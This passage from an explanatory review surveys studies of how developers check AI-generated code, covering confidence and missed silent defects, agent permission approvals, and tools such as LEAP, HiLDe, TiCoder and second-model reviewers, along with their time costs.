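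The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. One task was to add a student's name and age to a database. If the code pastes the name straight into the database command, an attacker can enter a "name" that contains a command of their own, which is called SQL injection. About 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code that was open to this attack, compared with 7% (one person) of those without the assistant.

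On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote secure solutions trusted it less than people who wrote insecure ones.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. Across all five tasks, the assistant's effect on security just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). In another early experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with only 10% more security bugs when programmers wrote C with an assistant than without one, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). Perry and colleagues also had mixed results on their one task in C. We can't infer much from either experiment about how secure generated code is today. The finding about confidence is more likely to still hold because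 it concerns people, and a more recent experiment with an agent supports it.

### Confident and wrong

After the interviews described earlier, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment for *Looks Fine to Me*. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python as intermediate, each did six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On another two, it had an obvious fault that made the provided checks fail. On the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

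Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had found and fixed the defect.

They had not just accepted the code and moved on. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. The researchers traced how far this extra checking got:

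| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

The biggest drop is between the first two stages. Many participants reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. To think of the refund test, a participant had to ask what the code might have got wrong. Five participants ran checks that produced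 evidence of a defect but failed to recognise what it meant.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had fixed the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

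After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been faulty. In the second half, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checking no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted and they recognised more of the defects those checks exposed. Some of the improvement may come from practice with this kind of task.

An obvious failure seemed to make participants briefly more alert, as would be expected if they had been complacent. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

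The overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. The overall figure is also about half that in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, where people found 80% of the faults planted in code they had made with a model. The two experiments differed in their tasks, their faults, and what participants knew. In one, participants knew that every program contained faults. In the other, they had to decide for themselves whether to keep looking, as developers do at work. In the assertion experiment, people judged single lines badly and confidently, and here they did so even when they could run the code.

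### Supervising agents at work

The survey of agent users by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. The answers are self-reports, collected from volunteers in August and September 2026, and may well make the respondents' supervision look better than it is.

Most respondents (83%) said agents had lightened their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both, which is possible because an agent can take over many hours of easy typing and leave a few hours of difficult reading. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was the activity that the most respondents found very demanding (59%). Reviewing large or multi-file changes was difficult for 55%, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

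Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers knowingly take on cognitive debt. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to agree, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and causation could run in either direction.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about the actions agents ask permission for. They were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some of these actions without a close look (61% against 67%). The sample is small, so they could actually be much more cautious about actions than other developers, or somewhat less. However, respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without a close look, including destructive commands and reading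 files that contain passwords.

Respondents who knew about the dangers were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those who had heard of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many requests they approve. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other respondents did, for six of the seven types of action.

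Approving a request without close review isn't necessarily a mistake. The action may be harmless or familiar, or the agent may be working on a copy of the project where it can't do much damage. Wu and colleagues treat such approvals as a habit rather than an error, and they didn't measure whether any led to harm.

### When checking less is reasonable

Developers can justify checking less as their tools improve. Checking a reliable agent's code takes attention away from other work, and a missed fault in a weekend project may do no harm. Many participants in these studies reasoned this way. Eleven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable handing over tasks that were simple, non-critical or easy to verify, and seven avoided generating code in hobby projects or when they wanted to learn.

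The argument can be made precise. Suppose a share q of an agent's functions is faulty, a check catches a share c of the faults, and each fault costs D more minutes if it turns up later than if the developer catches it now. A check that takes V minutes then pays for itself if

c × q × D > V

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. If a five-minute check catches that share of faults and 20% of functions are faulty, the check is worthwhile when a missed fault would take more than about an hour to deal with. If only 2% are faulty, that threshold rises to about 11 hours. Better tools therefore justify less checking where faults are quick to deal with, but not for the payroll function, where a single fault may mean correcting the pay of 2,000 people. Catching twice as many faults in the same five minutes would halve these thresholds, so a developer whose checks rarely find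 anything has a reason to improve them as well as a reason to stop.

To use this argument, the developer needs evidence about q for her own kind of work. A general impression that the agent is reliable isn't enough, because it rests mostly on faults she noticed. She could pick accepted functions at random and examine them thoroughly. As with test runs, 100 functions without a fault would suggest that at most about 3% are faulty, but only if her examination would have caught every fault. If it caught 39% of them, the same clean record would be compatible with a fault rate between 7% and 8%. She would also need separate records for payroll rules and page layouts, since a good record on one is weak evidence about the other, and new records after a major change of model.

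Evidence about D matters just as much. D should be low if faults show up quickly and the developer can undo the damage, as with a misplaced button. It is high if a fault can go unnoticed for months, as with missing invoices, or if an agent's command has deleted the only copy of a file.

The argument also assumes that developers check more where the risk is higher. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described doing this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, from documentation to security work, explained only 2%. Activity is a crude measure of risk, and individual developers may have had good reasons for their choices. But if most developers were matching their supervision to the risk, activity would probably have mattered more.

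There is better evidence that experienced users change how they supervise. Wu and colleagues cite usage data from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent act without asking more often, but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for signs of trouble. This could be a more efficient use of attention, but it doesn't help with defects that give no sign.

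The formula leaves out what a developer learns by checking. Each skipped check may be reasonable by itself, but she learns less when she checks less, and as failures become rarer she gets less practice at recognising them. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to follow developers for months or years and periodically test how many faults they can still find without help. Shen and Tamkin, whose own experiment took about an hour, call for such longer studies.

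## Ways to make checking easier or more reliable

Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did some extra checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect in the code they were checking. A tool or habit can help by making a check quick enough that developers bother to run it, or by pointing them to something they would not have thought to check. In the payroll function, the developer could find the wrong comparison operator as soon as she looked at the right value. The missing holidays are harder to find because no line of the code mentions them.

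### Displaying what the code does

A live programming environment displays the values a program computes beside its lines and updates them as the programmer edits. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes LEAP, a Python editor that combines this display with an AI assistant. The assistant offers five suggestions in a side panel. When the developer previews one, LEAP inserts it into her file, runs it on her example input and displays the intermediate values. In an ordinary editor, she would have to choose which values to print, add the print statements, run the code and match the output to the lines, and repeat this for each suggestion.

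The researchers tested LEAP on 17 people, mostly students. Eight had the live values, and nine had the same editor with a Run button and an output panel. There were two tasks, and for each task everybody had ten minutes and the same five suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table with gaps, and two of the suggestions were correct.

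Six attempts at judging the suggestions failed, all among people without live values. In three of them, participants submitted code for the letter task without noticing that it handled ties wrongly, which is overreliance. One of these participants had relied on the code's opening comment, which said that it resolved ties alphabetically. In the other three attempts, participants ran out of time on the table task while still judging the suggestions. The researchers call this underreliance, though these participants were trying to use the suggestions and were too slow. Of the eight people with live values, five found the error with ties by noticing that two pairs had the same count.

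The difference between the groups was not significant on either task. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, and none of the eight with them did, but with so few participants this only suggests that the display helped. Participants with live values reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration on the table task. They did not on the letter task, perhaps because more of them found the fault and then had to repair it. Time did not differ significantly on either task. The suggestions came from 2023 models, so the study is better evidence of how people check code than of how often code from current models needs checking.

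A live display would help expose the time-zone fault in the expiry function. For a token issued at 16:00 UTC on a server five hours behind, the developer would see an expiry time of 17:00 next to a current time of 11:00, and might wonder why a one-hour token had six hours left. The display would help less with the payroll function's missing holidays, which would show up only if she entered dates that included one. The program must also be safe to run repeatedly, so she couldn't try the invoice job this way on the real invoicing service.

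### Displaying the choices in the code

A model considers many tokens at each step, but the developer sees only the one that the software picked. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that also shows some of the others. The assistant highlights places in the code where a different token would have changed what the program does. The developer can open a highlight to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation. If she picks one, the model rewrites the code that follows.

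The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which code to highlight. It can be high for a variable name, which hardly matters, and very low for an unsafe function that thousands of programs use. HiLDe therefore uses a second model to estimate how much each alternative would change the program, and combines this estimate with the first model's uncertainty. In early trials, people found code with too many highlights overwhelming.

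Eighteen programmers, most of them students, each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete suggestions. The four tasks, two in Python and two in C, all had security pitfalls. The researchers had picked tasks and prompts that tended to produce vulnerable code, and they didn't tell participants to focus on security. Participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a significant reduction of 31%. They also made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HiLDe.

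One task was to store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. A deliberately slow hash function makes guessing passwords from a stolen database take longer. HiLDe offered such functions among its alternatives, but the ordinary assistant suggested only a fast one. Every participant who used the ordinary assistant for this task stored passwords insecurely. Several people saw the same pattern repeated across its suggestions and took that as a sign of standard practice. The programmer in *Grounded Copilot* similarly trusted a method because every suggestion called it.

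HiLDe can't help with an option it doesn't list. In another task, the program had to refuse any file outside a permitted folder. Participants with HiLDe often picked an alternative that blocked the obvious way around this rule, but none dealt with symbolic links, files that point to another location. The only participant who did was using the ordinary assistant and had looked up the documentation. Participants were equally confident in their solutions with either assistant.

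The `<` in the payroll function is a good candidate for highlighting, because changing that one token would include the final day. HiLDe could show the developer that choice even if she had never thought about it. Handling the missing holidays would take several new lines and a calendar, so no single alternative token is likely to reveal that they were left out.

### Settling the requirement before reading the code

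Prompts leave out requirements, so some tools ask developers what they want. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which asks these questions in the form of tests.

Suppose a developer asks for a function `f` that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. She means exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`, but hasn't said so. An exchange adapted from the paper's example runs as follows:

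1. The model writes several candidate functions and several possible tests, which the developer doesn't see yet. Candidate A accepts any number of sequences and allows a capital at the start. B accepts any number of lowercase sequences. C accepts exactly two.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.

| Possible test | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f("Aa_bb") == True` | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
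| `f("aa_bb_cc") == True` | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| `f("aa_bb") == True` | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

3. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group of candidates by the larger. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1 and will eliminate half of them whatever the developer answers. A test that they all pass scores 0.
4. TiCoder picks one of the two tests with the top score and asks whether `f("aa_bb_cc")` should return true. The developer says no, so it discards A and B.
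5. It asks whether `f("aa_bb")` should return true. She says yes, and receives C together with the test she has approved.

She has now stated a requirement she might never have thought to write down, and she has a test to rerun after later changes. But if she had mistakenly said yes at step 4, TiCoder would have discarded the only correct candidate.

In a study of TiCoder, 15 programmers each did three short tasks in which they decided which of several suggestions, if any, was correct. With a plain list of five suggestions, they were right about 40% of the time. With the version of TiCoder in which they first answered two questions about whether a test should pass, they were right 84% of the time, a significant improvement. With the version in which they had to supply the expected result themselves, they were right 64% of the time, not significantly better than with the plain list. Both versions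 significantly reduced the effort that participants reported.

Supplying a test's expected result was harder than it looks. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the correct answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to work it out answered 3. Everyone who saw the test with 0 already filled in agreed with it, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with a wrong answer.

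The study probably overstates TiCoder's benefit a little. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate at least one wrong suggestion, so participants who answered correctly had three or four suggestions left to judge instead of five. In practice, the suggestions may all share a fault. If every version of the payroll function counts Christmas Day as a working day, a test of Christmas week can't separate them and scores 0, so TiCoder gives it no priority. Such shared faults are common, as Richter and Papadakis found with flawed descriptions.

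Verifiable literate programming puts a readable description between the prompt and the code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (July 2026), Yuan, Lu and colleagues first looked at 394 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They judged that a reader could recognise 82% of the bugs from a plain-English account of what the code did. Between 44% and 47% of these recognisable bugs came from something the prompt had not specified.

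Their tool translates the generated Python into a restricted form of English, mostly by fixed rules, though a model still writes the short phrases that describe library calls. A line produced by a fixed rule can only describe the code that is there, whereas a model's summary can describe something the code doesn't do, as did the comment that misled a participant in the LEAP study. Such errors matter because readable text can be persuasive. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers adopted more AI-generated code when it had comments, whatever their expertise.

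The developer doesn't have to read the whole description. A model matches the description's lines with the prompt's sentences and looks for lines that nothing in the prompt supports, sentences that no line carries out, and matched pairs that seem to conflict. It turns these into questions for the developer, and the tool repairs the code based on her answers. Finally, an automatic checker searches, up to a set limit, for inputs that violate any properties she has approved.

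This tool raised the share of tasks on which the code passed all its tests. Depending on the model and benchmark, the share was 28.7% to 73.2% without the tool and 65.4% to 93.5% with it. But the "user" in these trials was another language model that had access to the correct solution, and therefore to every requirement. A real developer may have to look up the answer or may get it wrong. In a smaller trial, four programmers and four people with little programming experience did eight tasks between them. The tool compared well with TiCoder and two other methods, especially on long programs, but slowed people down on short ones.

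For the payroll function, the description might include a line like "if the weekday of the date is less than 5, add 1 to the count". The tool might then prompt the developer to define "working day" for this firm, since it looks for terms whose meaning depends on the field. If it didn't, she would have to notice the problem in the English description after missing it in the Python. Yuan and colleagues report that many of the remaining failures on their general programming benchmark involved operations that the prompt never mentioned.

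### Asking for an argument that can be checked

In January 2026, Murphy et al. proposed abductive vibe coding, in which a developer checks an argument that the code does its job instead of reading the code line by line. The agent starts with that claim and splits it into smaller claims that would together make it true, until each remaining claim is specific enough to check.

For the invoice job, the main claim might be that every customer receives exactly one invoice. The agent could support it with four others:

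- A separate system sends Swiss customers one invoice each.
- The list contains every other customer exactly once.
- The invoicing service accepts each invoice within five attempts.
- Whenever `post_invoice` reports a failure, the service has not accepted the invoice.

Software then checks whether the smaller claims imply the main one, and verifies those it can from the source code. The developer gets the rest as a checklist. She can ask the finance department about the Swiss customers. The third claim looks doubtful because after five failures the code moves on to the next customer without alerting anybody. The fourth is easy to overlook when reading the code. If the service accepts an invoice but its reply gets lost, the job will send the customer a second one.

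The checklist is useful even if the argument doesn't depend on how the code was written, because the finance department will give the same answer either way. Murphy et al. assume that the agent has no useful information about the program or the world, so every claim is a guess until someone confirms it.

The argument can go wrong at its first step, where the agent restates the request. In Murphy et al.'s sample, the user asks for a program that returns an integer risk score, but the agent's restatement allows any real number, and the program returns a decimal. A tool could verify that the program fits the restatement even though it doesn't fit the request. The method puts this step on the user's checklist, but the user has to spot the difference unaided. Murphy et al. describe work in progress and report no trials with users, so it isn't yet known whether developers would work through such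 a checklist carefully or just tick off the items.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

Having another model review the code takes little effort, but how much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Similarly, if a model writes code based on a false assumption, a reviewing model that shares the assumption will approve it.

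*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code, but the result gives reason to doubt that a model from another company provides an independent opinion.

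In March 2026, Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, had AI models review three sets of five short functions. Each function had one planted fault, and each model reviewed it five times. The first set had textbook faults, such as a loop that stops one step early, and Claude found all five every time. In the second set, each function broke a convention in a field such as insurance or tax. Claude always found three of these faults and found a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that interpolated interest rates linearly, where the bond market's convention is to work with logarithms.

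Four reviewers checked the third set, including Amazon Q, which runs on a Claude model. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the fault.

| What the code got wrong | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
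| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Which medical codes may come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel function had swapped the required reserves for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude gave the swapped values as the correct international rule. A second model helped here only if it was Gemini. No combination of these reviewers would have caught the medical fault.

Fifteen planted faults are far too few to estimate how often reviewers miss faults in ordinary code, and Zietsman designed them to test whether domain knowledge is what matters. Five runs of one model on one function also provide much less evidence than five separate faults would. The tests Zietsman wrote for comparison caught every fault, but they targeted faults whose locations were already known. The experiments do show that a reviewer's success on familiar mistakes poorly predicts its success where the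 rule is obscure.

Giving an AI reviewer the conventions that the code must follow may make its review more useful. In the second experiment, the functions' descriptions at first inadvertently stated the conventions, so Claude could simply compare the code with the description, and Zietsman had to remove the conventions to test Claude's own knowledge. A payroll developer should therefore supply the staff handbook along with the code. Without it, an AI reviewer may well bring up public holidays, since many programs handle them, but it can't determine whether this firm counts the final day.

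In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran a larger comparison with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Ten of the pieces were code. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Based on their separate scores, the two models would have found about 64% together if their misses had been independent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The study used an automatic matcher to identify which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

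AI reviewers also report faults that don't exist. On code, only 47% of the problems Claude reported and 36% of those GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real faults that nobody planted. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also describes models that report errors in correct code, and says that more detailed instructions may make them do so more often. A developer has to investigate each report, and if most turn out to be wrong, she may stop reading them closely.

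### Smaller changes and predictions

Developers are often advised to ask for less code at a time, which requires no new tool. There is good reason to expect this to help, since many developers find large changes difficult to review, and passing patches in *SWE-Proof* were more often faulty when the changes were larger. But the larger changes were also harder tasks, so splitting them into smaller pieces might not remove the faults, and could even hide a fault in how the pieces fit together.

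Several participants in the HiLDe study said they liked making small changes or working line by line, but this is evidence only of what they preferred. *(Im)Paired Programming* came closer to testing whether smaller pieces of code help. However, the students who received only short snippets also had to write nearly everything themselves, and that, rather than the size of the snippets, may have helped them understand their code.

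Developers can also predict what the code should contain before reading it. A developer who has decided that the payroll function needs a loop, a weekend check and a list of holidays will notice if the list is missing. She still has to remember the holidays herself, but she does so before seeing a tidy function that could make her think the code is complete.

Predicting what the code will look like can mislead a developer, though. One participant in the LEAP study admitted to focusing on whether a suggestion solved the problem the way they would have, rather than on whether it was correct. Predicting the code's output instead avoids this. For example, before looking at the function, the payroll developer can write down that Christmas week contains four working days, then run the code and compare the result.

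The version of TiCoder that asked for expected results is a partial test of this habit, because participants had to predict results before they saw any code. They did better on average than people with a plain list, but the difference was not significant, and their wrong predictions led the tool to discard correct code. Without such a tool, a wrong prediction does less harm, because the developer sees that her answer differs from the program's and has to find out which is right.

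### What each remedy costs in developer time

| Remedy | Measured effect on time during the session | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Live values (LEAP) | No significant difference | Supplying an example and reading the values |
| Highlighted choices (HiLDe) | About 2 minutes more per task | Comparing alternatives |
| Approving tests (TiCoder) | About 45 to 75 seconds less per task, not significant | Answering questions about tests |
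| Verifiable literate programming | Slower on short tasks, a better trade on long ones | Answering questions about the description |
| Abductive vibe coding | Not measured | Working through the checklist |
| A second model as reviewer | Developer time not measured | Investigating its reports |
| Smaller changes | Not measured separately | Writing more prompts |
| Predicting results | Measured only as part of TiCoder | Working out the answer |

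Tasks took an average of 515 seconds with HiLDe and 396 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants spent 76 seconds considering each suggestion they accepted, up from 36. If the averages for vulnerabilities cover each participant's two tasks together, participants spent a little over three extra minutes for every vulnerability they avoided. That is a short time to spend avoiding a flaw that could expose a company's passwords. In ordinary code with fewer pitfalls, the same two extra minutes per task would prevent much less.

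A second model takes up more of a developer's time when it raises more false alarms. If she needs two minutes to investigate each report, she will spend about four minutes for every planted error found at Claude's rate in Song's experiment, and five and a half at GPT-5.4's. She may also spend time investigating false alarms when the code has no faults.

Answering questions can also take a lot of time. With GPT-5.4, verifiable literate programming asked about 9 questions per task on ordinary programming problems and 86 on long programs from finance papers. Assuming each answer takes 20 seconds, that is 3 minutes for an ordinary problem and almost half an hour for a long program. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so half an hour of answering them could be worthwhile for a complicated trading program. But the payroll developer might need less than 3 minutes to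 read her twelve lines herself.

TiCoder's average saving came from an experiment in which participants chose among five suggestions. A developer who receives a single function has no list to shorten, so she would have to make up the time spent answering questions in some other way, such as by writing fewer tests herself. If she already knows the holiday rule, she can write the test for Christmas week in perhaps half a minute and put it in the prompt before the assistant writes any code.
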